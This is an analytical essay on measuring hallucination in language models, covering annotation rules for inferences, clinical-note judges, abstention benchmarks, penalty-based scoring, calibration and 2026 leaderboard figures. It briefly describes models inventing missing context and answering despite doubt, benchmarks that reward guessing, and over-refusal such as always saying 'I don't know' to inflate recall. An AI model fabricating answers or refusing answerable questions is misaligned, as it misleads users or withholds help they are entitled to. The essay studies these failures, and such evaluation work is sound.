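Zaenen and her co-authors considered the first three kinds of inference well defined and world knowledge less so, and argued that some of the competition's examples fit none of the four. The computational linguist Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that this kind of inference is hard to delimit, but that ordinary readers recognise it and useful language systems need it. Zaenen's group answered that sorting inferences into kinds does not mean excluding any.

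Both sides had a point, because ordinary readers can judge whether an inference is acceptable, but a "yes" does not record what the inference depends on. If an annotator marks both "somebody flew" and "Dana attended" as following from the file, the labels don't show that only the second could be false if the plane turned back. Researchers later renamed the task natural language inference, and several automatic hallucination checkers use models trained on it, so their scores depend partly on which inferences the annotators of the training data accepted.

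### Circumstantial inference in dialogue summaries

Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, encountered this problem when checking summaries of everyday conversations. Two linguists marked every summary passage that distorted the dialogue or had no evidence in it, and one of the researchers then sorted the errors by type. Many errors fitted no existing type, so the researchers added *circumstantial inference*, for conclusions a model draws from circumstantial but not direct evidence.

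In one dialogue, Greg greets Betsy with "Hi, honey" and tells her he has to work late. She asks about Johnny, and it turns out that the two take turns at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary called Johnny "their son", which nobody in the conversation had said.

Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the errors in summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, two models from 2023, but 1% of the errors in summaries by BART, an older and smaller model. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an error of any type.

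The researchers explain the pattern with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Parents, for example, do not tell each other that Johnny is their son. A scoring rule that requires direct evidence therefore penalises a summary for stating what the speakers could take for granted.

The new category still mixes good inferences with weak ones. Two people who call each other "honey" and share the kindergarten run are normally the child's parents. In another of the paper's examples, Peyton has asked Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron answers "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary calls Peyton a daughter. This inference is weaker, because people also call their partners "honey", adults play video games, and Peyton can be a man's name. Ferracane and colleagues still find it plausible,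 so the judgment depends heavily on the rule a reader has in mind.

They also had a separate error category for added world knowledge. When a speaker said "I will vote for Biden anyway", a summary with "Joe Biden" counted as inconsistent, though few readers would object to the added first name.

### Grades between supported and hallucinated

Bao and colleagues replaced the two labels with four in *FaithBench*. Annotators could mark a passage in a summary as unwanted, questionable or benign, and anything they left unmarked counted as consistent with the source. *Unwanted* content either contradicts the source or is neither inferable from it nor factual. *Questionable* content is what some people would call a hallucination and others would not. *Benign* content is clearly unfaithful to the source, and so a hallucination in that sense, but world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports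 it, so readers find it acceptable or even welcome.

Each summary takes the worst label of any passage in it. For four of the ten models tested, the table shows the share of summaries that count as hallucinated under three ways of counting, and each model's rank among the ten.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Unwanted, questionable or benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% (1st) | 52.5% (1st) | 65.6% (joint 2nd) |
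| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.3% (2nd) | 54.1% (2nd) | 62.3% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% (4th) | 62.3% (5th) | 83.6% (joint 7th) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5% (9th) | 75.4% (8th) | 83.6% (joint 7th) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-7B score equally badly on the strictest count, but Qwen's summaries contained unwanted content far more often. For about a fifth of Claude's summaries, the worst label was "benign".

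All the rates are high because Bao and colleagues selected summaries on which automatic checkers disagreed. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often these models, now superseded, hallucinated in general. The label "benign" is also broader than "default conclusion", because it covers true facts that a model adds from memory, such as the year of an election, as well as inferences from the text.

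Annotators agreed less when the labels were finer. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.748 when they separated consistent summaries from unwanted ones. It fell to 0.679 when benign summaries were grouped with the consistent ones, and to 0.58 when "questionable" became a third class. These figures were measured after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

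### Annotation rules that exempt reasonable inferences

Annotators for two 2026 datasets label text as either hallucinated or not, but are told to leave some inferences unmarked. *LongNovel* (2026), which tests hallucination checkers on summaries of Chinese and English novels, does not count "reasonable inference", simplified motives or loosely described events as hallucinations. In one of its examples, snow has stranded an army in the north, and a character says that its morale will peak in spring and that the court must act soon. A summary is allowed to say that the army's leader "is expected to march south in the spring", although the novel does not say so directly.

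The exemption does not cover feelings. In another example, a character sneers that a man who framed his father got what he deserved. The summary says that the character felt satisfaction, and the guidelines count this as a fabrication because they forbid inventing emotions. But the sneer is good evidence of satisfaction. The same guidelines let a summary infer what some soldiers think of themselves from the way they mock others, so it is unclear why a summary should not infer satisfaction from a sneer.

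Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, wrote rules for a dataset of 20,000 answers to questions about images. Annotators mark whatever the image does not support, including details more specific than it allows, but leave plausible visual inferences alone. The rules give these examples:

| Answer | What the image shows | What annotators mark |
|---|---|---|
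| "This is a street in Paris" | The Eiffel Tower in the background | Nothing |
| "This is a beach in Thailand" | A generic tropical beach | "Thailand" |
| "The man is a teacher" | No sign of his job | "teacher" |
| "The man is a teacher" | He is standing in front of a classroom of students | Nothing |
| "He looks sad because he lost his job" | A sad expression, a termination notice and a box of office belongings | Nothing |

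These verdicts match the claim test. A man standing in front of a class is normally its teacher, but a tropical beach is not normally in Thailand. None of the accepted answers strictly follows from the image. Las Vegas has a replica of the Eiffel Tower, so a casino sign in the same picture should defeat the answer "Paris". The rules contain no instruction for annotators to look for such defeaters.

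They also give little credit for caution. Annotators leave words such as "possibly" unmarked and judge the claim they qualify. Under a strict reading, "possibly Thailand" gets the same mark as "Thailand", even though Mickus and colleagues describe expressing uncertainty as desirable.

Agreement was much higher for the novels. Two annotators who checked 204 of *LongNovel*'s summaries had an agreement score of 0.902 on whether a summary contained a hallucination. For the images, where three people judged each answer, agreement was 0.41 for randomly chosen model outputs and 0.57 for answers in which human writers had planted a mistake. The two measures may not be directly comparable, and the tasks also differed. The annotators for the novels saw each faulty summary beside a clean one, and many of the faults had been inserted deliberately. *LongNovel* notes that this pairing filters out ambiguous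 cases, where an exemption for reasonable inference matters most.

Automatic checkers may also fail to apply a written exemption. In one *LongNovel* example, a character says "just wait quietly", and the summary reports that he told someone to wait quietly for the right moment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged this as a hallucination. It wrongly flagged 24% of the clean summaries for the shortest texts and 39% for texts twice as long, though some of these errors may not have involved inferences.

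### A literal judge and a lenient judge in medicine

Clinical notes show how far a rate can move when the rule changes. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, took 100 anonymised transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients and had a language model write a note from each. The notes were in the SOAP format, which has sections for what the patient reports (subjective), what the doctor finds (objective), the assessment and the plan. The researchers sorted claims in such notes into five tiers, the second of which has two parts:

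| Tier | In the conversation | In the note | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | "I have a headache" | Headache | Supported |
| 2a. Paraphrase | Pain after every meal | Postprandial pain | Supported |
| 2b. Drug name | Glucophage, a brand name | Metformin, the same drug | Supported |
| 3. Inference | Burning stomach pain and use of antacids | Likely peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
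| 4. Overreach | "No family history" | Family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
| 5. Contradiction | Patient denies drinking alcohol | An alcohol-related condition | Hallucinated |

The boundary between tiers 3 and 4 matters most here, and the tier 4 example does not illustrate it well. A family history of diabetes contradicts "no family history", so the example belongs in tier 5.

Two versions of a language-model judge then checked the notes. The literal judge was told to mark as hallucinated anything not directly stated in the conversation. The inference-aware judge was told to accept paraphrases and any inference that a trained clinician would draw. For each claim, it first looked for a statement or synonym in the conversation, then checked whether the claim was a reasonable inference. It could mark the claim as hallucinated only if both checks failed. On average, the literal judge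 flagged 35.2% of claims, the inference-aware judge 9.1% and human annotators 10.4%.

The 26-point drop doesn't measure how many good inferences the literal judge rejected, because some of the disagreements between the judges are only about wording. The judges disagree on ten of the 15 claims the paper discusses in detail, and five of those ten involve only wording. For example, the literal judge flagged "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and lisinopril because the patient had used the brand name Zestril. A literal judge with a medical dictionary would have accepted both.

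The second judge had such a dictionary because it could look up terms and drug names in medical databases. It also compared each claim with facts from every section of the note. The first judge had missed a penicillin allergy because the allergy was in a different section from the claim that relied on it. The researchers made all these changes at once, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from accepting inferences.

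The sample note in the paper also suggests that the second judge was too lenient. A man with burning stomach pain has been taking ibuprofen almost daily for six months. His doctor says they will need to do some tests, orders one for a bacterium that causes ulcers, stops the ibuprofen and prescribes a drug to protect the stomach. The note's assessment begins "Peptic ulcer disease", and the judge accepted this as a valid inference. The conversation supports only the weaker claim that the doctor suspects an ulcer.

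The plan also says to consider referring the patient to a specialist if the symptoms persist. The doctor never mentioned this, but the judge accepted it because guidelines recommend it. It is reasonable to assume by default that doctors normally follow guidelines, but the plan records what this doctor decided, and a colleague who reads it will assume that she discussed a referral. The same sentence adds an endoscopy, which she did not mention either. The judge's instructions said to flag any procedure absent from the conversation.

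Other details in the note look like plain fabrications. It gives the patient's age as 54, which is not in the transcript, though the doctor may have seen it in the chart. It also records "a 15 pack-year history" of smoking. A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, but the patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. If he smoked two packs a day, the figure would be about 30.

Neither detail is among the 15 claims the paper discusses. The two fabrications it discusses, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, do not appear in the sample note. So there is little published evidence that the second judge catches the fabrications models actually produce.

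The researchers work for Augnito, a company that sells documentation software to doctors and hospitals, and a company in that business benefits from a lower hallucination rate. They present the closeness of 9.1% and 10.4% as near parity with human judgment. But two judges can flag similar shares of claims without flagging the same claims. If humans flag a share *h* and a judge flags a share *j*, the share on which they disagree lies anywhere between |*h* − *j*| and *h* + *j*:

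| Judge | Flags | Least possible disagreement with humans | Greatest possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 35.2% | 24.8% | 45.6% |
| Inference-aware | 9.1% | 1.3% | 19.5% |
| A judge that never flags anything | 0% | 10.4% | 10.4% |

The averages show that the inference-aware judge disagreed with the humans less often than the literal one, since even its worst case is better than the literal judge's best. But a judge that never flagged anything would also beat the literal judge on this measure, even though it would catch no fabrications. To show that the inference-aware judge works, Vachhani and colleagues would need to report what share of the claims flagged by humans it also flagged.

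### The case for literal scoring

When a scoring rule accepts only what the transcript states, its verdicts are easy to check. Anyone can search the transcript for a penicillin allergy, but checking "likely peptic ulcer disease" takes medical training. If the judge is a language model, it may also make the same factual error as the model that wrote the note, and so accept an inference based on that error as reasonable. This is less likely under a literal rule, because the verdict doesn't depend on what the judge considers plausible.

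Literal scoring should also be more consistent, and the falling agreement in Bao and colleagues' study is some evidence for that. But the advantage is smaller than it seems, because someone still has to decide whether "emesis" means the same as "vomiting" and whether "Joe Biden" adds anything to "Biden".

The strongest reason to count inferences as fabrications is the harm a wrong inference can do. Ferracane and colleagues, who defend circumstantial inference in casual conversation, warn that inferring diabetes from a discussion of blood sugar matters more than guessing how two people are related. Doctors use pack-years to decide whom to screen for lung cancer, so an invented figure could cause a patient to miss a scan. A hospital might reasonably prefer the literal judge as a filter. Staff would review about a third of the claims instead of a tenth, but they would be much less likely to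 miss a fabricated detail.

A filter only selects what a person should look at. The same number is misleading when a developer treats it as a fabrication rate, uses it to rank models or rewards a model for lowering it, because the easiest way to lower it is to stop inferring. Vachhani and colleagues warn that this could produce notes that are faithful to the transcript but clinically incomplete. Developers who report separate counts, as Bao and colleagues do for unwanted and benign content, don't have to choose a single rule for both purposes.

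### Questions that leave something out

The same difficulty arises when a benchmark tests whether models decline to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues collected more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, and two of their six categories concern missing information. With *underspecified context*, the situation that the question is about lacks a key detail, and the question would be answerable if that detail were supplied. With *underspecified intent*, the question itself leaves unclear what the user wants. The main score is recall:

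recall = questions on which the model rightly abstained / all questions that call for abstention

Many of these questions lack information that no default could supply. The researchers made some of them by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. If only "How many apples does she have left?" remains, any number is a fabrication. They found that models trained for step-by-step reasoning often invented the missing context and gave a definite answer, even after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Two such models, from early 2025, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from.

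The benchmark also includes questions where only a stereotype points to an answer. A typical one describes a grandfather and his grandson trying to book a taxi by phone and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The generalization that old people struggle with phones does not justify a claim about this man, because a grandfather who is at ease with his phone needs no explanation.

Other questions are harder to label. Someone who asks how many days February has leaves out the year, which affects the answer. But most years are not leap years, and few people would want the model to ask which year they mean. Whether the year is a "key" detail depends on whether the model may assume a typical one, which the definition leaves open. If an annotator labels the question underspecified, a model that answers "28" is counted as failing to abstain.

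Kirichenko and colleagues count caveats and partial answers as abstention, so an answer that states its assumption, such as "28, or 29 in a leap year", could count too. A small language model labels each response only "yes" or "no" for abstention, and its labels agreed with human ones 88% of the time. "I don't know" would get the same "yes" as the more useful answer, so a model that said it to everything would have a recall of 100%.

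To guard against this, the researchers also measure precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate, and report that it was generally high. But an unnecessary abstention lowers precision only if the question is labeled "answerable". If a question can be answered with a default but is labeled "should abstain", declining to answer it raises both scores.

*AgentAbstain* removes the reward for constant refusal by testing software agents on pairs of tasks. One version gives the agent everything it needs, and the other changes a single detail so that the agent should stop or ask. The agent must get both right to pass the pair, so one that always refuses scores 0. An agent that acts at random with probability *p* passes a pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs.

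A pair still has no task where a detail is missing but a default supplies it. Suppose an assistant has to book Dana a hotel for the board meeting. If the request includes the dates, the assistant should book. If it doesn't and the calendar shows two board meetings, the assistant should ask. A third version would leave out the dates but show only one board meeting in the calendar. An assistant that asked for the dates there would be over-refusing, and the other two versions would not reveal this.

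## What a choice between answering and abstaining costs

Whether to answer or abstain depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much worse a wrong answer is than none. For example, an assistant that asks for the dates of a board meeting already in the calendar wastes a little of someone's time, but booking a hotel for the wrong week wastes more.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs *L* points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

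p − (1 − p)L

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better when this expression is above zero, which means when

p > L / (1 + L)

| Penalty *L* | Answer if *p* exceeds | Correct answers that one error cancels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 9 |

This is the Lockean thesis with a threshold derived from the penalty for an error, and like that thesis it ignores why a claim is probable. If the probability that Dana attended the meeting is 0.95, an assistant should say she attended at all four penalties, but not at a penalty of 19 or more. It should say that she did not sit in seat 14C at any penalty below 179. Many defaults are less reliable than the one about attendance. A default that holds in 85% of cases justifies an answer at a penalty of 3 but not at 9, even if the file contains no evidence against the conclusion.

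If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess is worth making. Suppose someone asks what Dana presented, and "the budget" has a one in five chance of being right. That guess has an expected score of 0.2, while "the file doesn't say" scores 0.

### Coverage and risk

*Coverage* is the share of questions that a model answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a model gives only its most confident answers, coverage is low, and so is risk, provided that confidence is correlated with correctness. Lowering the confidence threshold adds more doubtful answers, so both usually rise until the model answers everything and its risk equals its ordinary error rate. A higher penalty for wrong answers moves the model back along this risk-coverage curve. Only more knowledge or a better confidence score can reduce the risk at a given coverage.

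In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions such as "In which years was Antonio López de Santa Anna vice president of Mexico?" They also repeated the test with an instruction to guess if unsure, because only correct answers would earn credit.

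| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97.4% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 36.8% | 57% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 98.5% | 78% |

In the ordinary test, o4-mini has higher accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) than GPT-5-mini, although it makes almost four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini abstains more often, which leaves it with 5.8 fewer correct answers per 100 questions but about 56 fewer wrong ones. A penalty of slightly more than a tenth of a point per error would therefore put GPT-5-mini ahead.

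Accuracy is the scoring rule with *L* = 0, so a model can never gain by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Developers choose models, data and training methods partly by such scores, which favours models that guess.

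### One-off facts and recurring regularities

Guessing begins earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none. Their argument turns the model into a classifier. Take a list of statements, half of them true statements from the training distribution and half random errors, and call a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that rarely generated errors would also have to classify statements well. More exactly, if *V* is the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors, then

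error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

where δ measures one kind of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. Classification is easy where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling. No pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, and every person has 364 wrong dates for each right one.

For arbitrary facts of this kind, the paper derives a bound from how often each fact occurs. Let *sr* be the share of the *N* training examples whose fact occurs exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%, and with 364 possible wrong answers per question,

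error rate ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample occur only once, about a fifth of further birthdays will not appear in it. A model that continues text in the style of its training data will still supply dates for the people whose birthdays it hasn't seen, but it can only guess them. Kalai and colleagues summarise this as a hallucination rate of at least 20%. The formula guarantees less: about 18% with a hundred million training examples, and about 8% with a million, even if δ is zero. Country capitals occur repeatedly in training data, so the bound predicts no errors about them, and models rarely make any.

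The paper does not discuss default reasoning, but its argument bears on it. Training text illustrates many times, in varied wording, that people who fly to a meeting normally attend it. The conclusion about Dana also depends on her flight and the absence of a defeater, both of which can be checked in the file. So a model can reach this default conclusion without recalling any one-off fact. The subject of her presentation is a one-off fact, and a model that names it without a source is guessing, as it would guess a birthday. In principle, then, developers could suppress these guesses without suppressing the inference.

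But repetition does not guarantee that a model learns a pattern. Kalai and colleagues note that models invent references to publications, although most publications appear in many places, and that models miscount letters because they process text in larger units. They attribute these errors to a poor fit between model and task. A model that has learned a default but fails to account for its defeaters has a similar fault, and more examples of the default would not fix it.

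A regularity that a model has learned can also shape what it makes up. When the researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, each gave a different wrong answer, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The models had learned that such letters usually abbreviate a name, which is a sound default, but they could not infer the right name from it.

### A check that removes errors and correct answers

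Kalai and colleagues also tested a consistency check on SimpleQA. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it abstains. The table shows the percentage of questions with each outcome before and after the researchers added the check. The figures for wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the scores they report.

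| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

The check removed some correct answers from every model, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it. But for every model it removed more errors than correct answers. The check raises Gemini 3 Pro's score once the penalty for an error exceeds about half a point, and it raises the other models' scores at smaller penalties.

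The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. With a penalty, the check raised every model's score. Without a penalty, abstaining is pointless, so they had the model choose the better of its two answers, which also raised every score. Stating the penalty alone did not make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without a stated rule are more realistic, since users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

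SimpleQA tests recall, so the correct answers that the check removed were remembered facts, not inferences from a text. On the file about Dana, the same check might well keep the inference while removing a fabrication. If the model is asked twice what she presented and is guessing, it may say "the budget" once and "the sales figures" once, and then abstain. If it is asked twice whether she attended, it will probably say yes both times, because the default supports the same answer each time. The check would fail if the model repeated a fabrication. It could also cause an over-refusal if the model answered "yes" once and "the file doesn't say" once.

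### Calibration and discrimination

Using a threshold to decide when to answer requires a confidence score, which can be good or bad in two separate ways. The score is *calibrated* if 70% of the answers given a score of 70% are right, and likewise at every other level. It *discriminates* well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

Suppose a model gets 750 of 1,000 questions right and attaches a confidence of 75% to every answer. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to abstain, because any threshold keeps all the answers or none. If it instead attached 20% to every right answer and 10% to every wrong one, it would be badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 15% would remove every wrong answer and keep every right one. If a model is calibrated, the threshold can be set at *L*/(1 + *L*), but the number of right answers lost there depends on discrimination,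 which is how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

A low calibration error therefore does not show that a model rarely hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that is always wrong but has zero calibration error because it assigns 0% confidence to every answer.

Poor discrimination is especially harmful to default conclusions. An assistant might have a single confidence level for everything a file doesn't state outright. If half of these claims are default conclusions, 95% of them true, and half are fabrications, 15% of them true, a confidence of 55% is perfectly calibrated. But with a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the assistant would withhold them all. Checking each claim for a supporting default and for defeaters would separate the two groups, so the assistant could assert the default conclusions and withhold the fabrications.

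A common measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or *AUROC*. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1, and confidence unrelated to correctness gives 0.5.

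### The price of fewer errors

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the term *utility tax* for the correct answers that a model must withhold to avoid errors. To estimate it, they simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, and drew a confidence score for each, with right answers tending to score higher. They calibrated the scores almost perfectly, so that any loss would come from weak discrimination between right and wrong answers, and then raised the confidence threshold for answering step by step.

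With an AUROC of 0.71, cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. At 0.85 the loss was about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. The paper's appendix defines the error rate as a share of *all* questions, including the unanswered ones. The results below are for 1,000 questions, of which the model would get 750 right and 250 wrong if it answered them all.

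| AUROC | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 360 | 50 | 590 | 12% |
| 0.85 | 540 | 50 | 410 | 8% |
| 0.95 | More than 712 | 50 | Fewer than 238 | Less than 7% |

In the first row, the model declines 590 questions and would have answered 390 of them correctly. Even so, about one in eight of the answers it gives is wrong. A user who hears "5% errors" will probably take it to mean 5% of the answers they receive. With the confidence distributions from the appendix, meeting that target would leave about 20 right answers and one wrong one per 1,000 questions. That figure depends on the extreme end of an artificial distribution, so it shows only that the loss of correct answers would be very large.

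Whether such a loss is worthwhile depends on the penalty. The same distributions show what the model should do under the answering rule, again per 1,000 questions:

| Penalty *L* | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Score | Score if it answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 250 | 0 | 750 | 750 |
| 1 | 723 | 200 | 77 | 523 | 500 |
| 3 | 527 | 99 | 374 | 230 | 0 |
| 9 | 84 | 7 | 909 | 21 | −1,500 |

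At a penalty of 1, the model should decline only 77 questions, and with a target of 5% it would lose more than it gained. At a penalty of 9, it should decline about nine questions in ten. If a model is poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, a developer who demands very few errors will get very few answers.

It is less certain how weak discrimination is in practice. Yona and colleagues find AUROC values of mostly 0.70 to 0.85 in published studies of factual questions. Their examples include an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies. These are old models, and a newer one could be better at separating its correct answers from its errors. If it also answered more questions correctly, it would lose fewer correct answers by abstaining, because a model that starts with 12% errors has fewer to remove than one that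 starts with 25%. Two scores with the same AUROC can also differ in how many correct answers they lose at a given target, so Yona and colleagues recommend publishing the whole trade-off curve.

Yona and colleagues argue that reducing errors will mean losing some correct answers as long as a model must either answer or abstain, and propose that it express its uncertainty instead. As evidence, they compare models' accuracy and reliability on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. Most models answer nearly everything and make many errors, while the cautious ones withhold some correct answers. No model has both high accuracy and high reliability, and they conjecture that current models cannot achieve both.

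### The trade-off in December 2026

Newer models provide a test of that conjecture. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark of difficult factual questions that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, reports three figures for each model:

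- accuracy = correct / all questions
- net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions
- hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + unanswered)

The net score is the scoring rule with *L* = 1. In December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum reasoning setting, led with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, because it gave wrong answers to about 12 of the 21 questions in every 100 that it did not get right.

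The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, so its denominator excludes correct answers. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article, misdescribes it as wrong answers divided by all answers, and then reports that Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%. Those cannot both be shares of the same total, because they add up to more than 100%. A model can also have a higher rate than another while making fewer errors. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 50% and a net score of 48, which imply that it got about 65% of questions right and 17% wrong. Fable 5.2 is right more often and wrong less often, yet its hallucination rate is higher.

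Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium reasoning setting has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so it answers less than about 4% of all questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that 4.2% was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The news article does not name the setting, but the rate matches the medium one. If it is the same result, Carbon's accuracy was at least 45%, and it answered at most 2.3% of all questions wrongly. At the high setting, its accuracy was 58% according to Artificial Analysis, and its hallucination rate was 11%, so it answered about 4.6% of all questions wrongly.

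These results are much better than what models achieved a year earlier. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero when the benchmark appeared, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. Version 1.1 is also harder, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. If errors on about one question in eight count as "few errors", Fable 5.2 is in the corner where Yona and colleagues found no models.

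With an error limit of 5%, there is still no model with an accuracy above about 72%. Such a model would have a net score above 67, and no model scores that high. Carbon at the high setting stays within the limit but gets 21 fewer questions in 100 right than Fable 5.2. That difference doesn't measure Carbon's utility tax, because nobody has published how many questions Carbon would get right if it had to answer them all.

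The best model still depends on the penalty for an error. The table gives scores per 100 questions, calculated from the published figures, with small discrepancies due to rounding.

| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | *L* = 0 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79 | 12 | 79 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 4.6 | 58 | 54 | 44 | 17 |
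| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 2.1 | 48 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.2 is clearly ahead when the penalty for errors is low, the three models are practically level at a penalty of 3, and Argon is ahead at 9. These scores apply the penalties after the models have answered. If a user told Fable 5.2 in advance that each error carried a nine-point penalty, it might abstain more and score better than it does in the table.

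Combining the figures into one index can lower a model's score when it replaces an abstention with a correct answer. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its overall Intelligence Index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 correctly answered one that it now declines. The higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to the index. But the hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, because its denominator excludes correct answers, and this would subtract about 0.14 points. The index would fall by about 0.04 points even though the model made no new errors.

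## What training models to say "I don't know" removes

A confidence threshold withholds answers after a model has produced them, and a developer can change it at any time. Developers can also make the model itself more cautious by training it to say "I don't know". In *supervised training*, the model learns to imitate example answers, some of which are "I don't know". In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the highest-rewarded ones more likely. Either method can remove correct answers along with errors. Researchers have mostly measured this loss of correct answers in small open models, on questions about recalled facts, so the results are only indirect evidence about default conclusions.

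### Relabelling the questions a model gets wrong

R-Tuning, a supervised method from 2024, begins by asking a model every question in a training set and marking its answers. According to *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each training example in the original version gives the right answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not. Later studies often use a simpler version, which replaces the answer with "I don't know" for every question the model got wrong.

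Training a model to say "I don't know" can remove many correct answers. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that accuracy fell from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a set of real web searches. Both drops are more than a third of the original accuracy. The paper cites earlier work by Cheng and colleagues beside these figures and does not name the model. Its own experiments show a similar loss on TriviaQA and a much smaller one on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B in percent, with the paper's proposed remedy, CRaFT, in the last row.

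| Training | TriviaQA: correct | Wrong | No answer | MMLU: correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0 | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0.1 |
| Original answers | 55.0 | 38.1 | 6.9 | 69.5 | 30.5 | 0 |
| Relabelled answers | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 |
| CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 |

Relabelling probably doesn't account for the whole loss on TriviaQA, since training on the original answers also lowered accuracy, by 12 points. The mix of examples matters too, because four out of five answers in the relabelled training sets were "I don't know".

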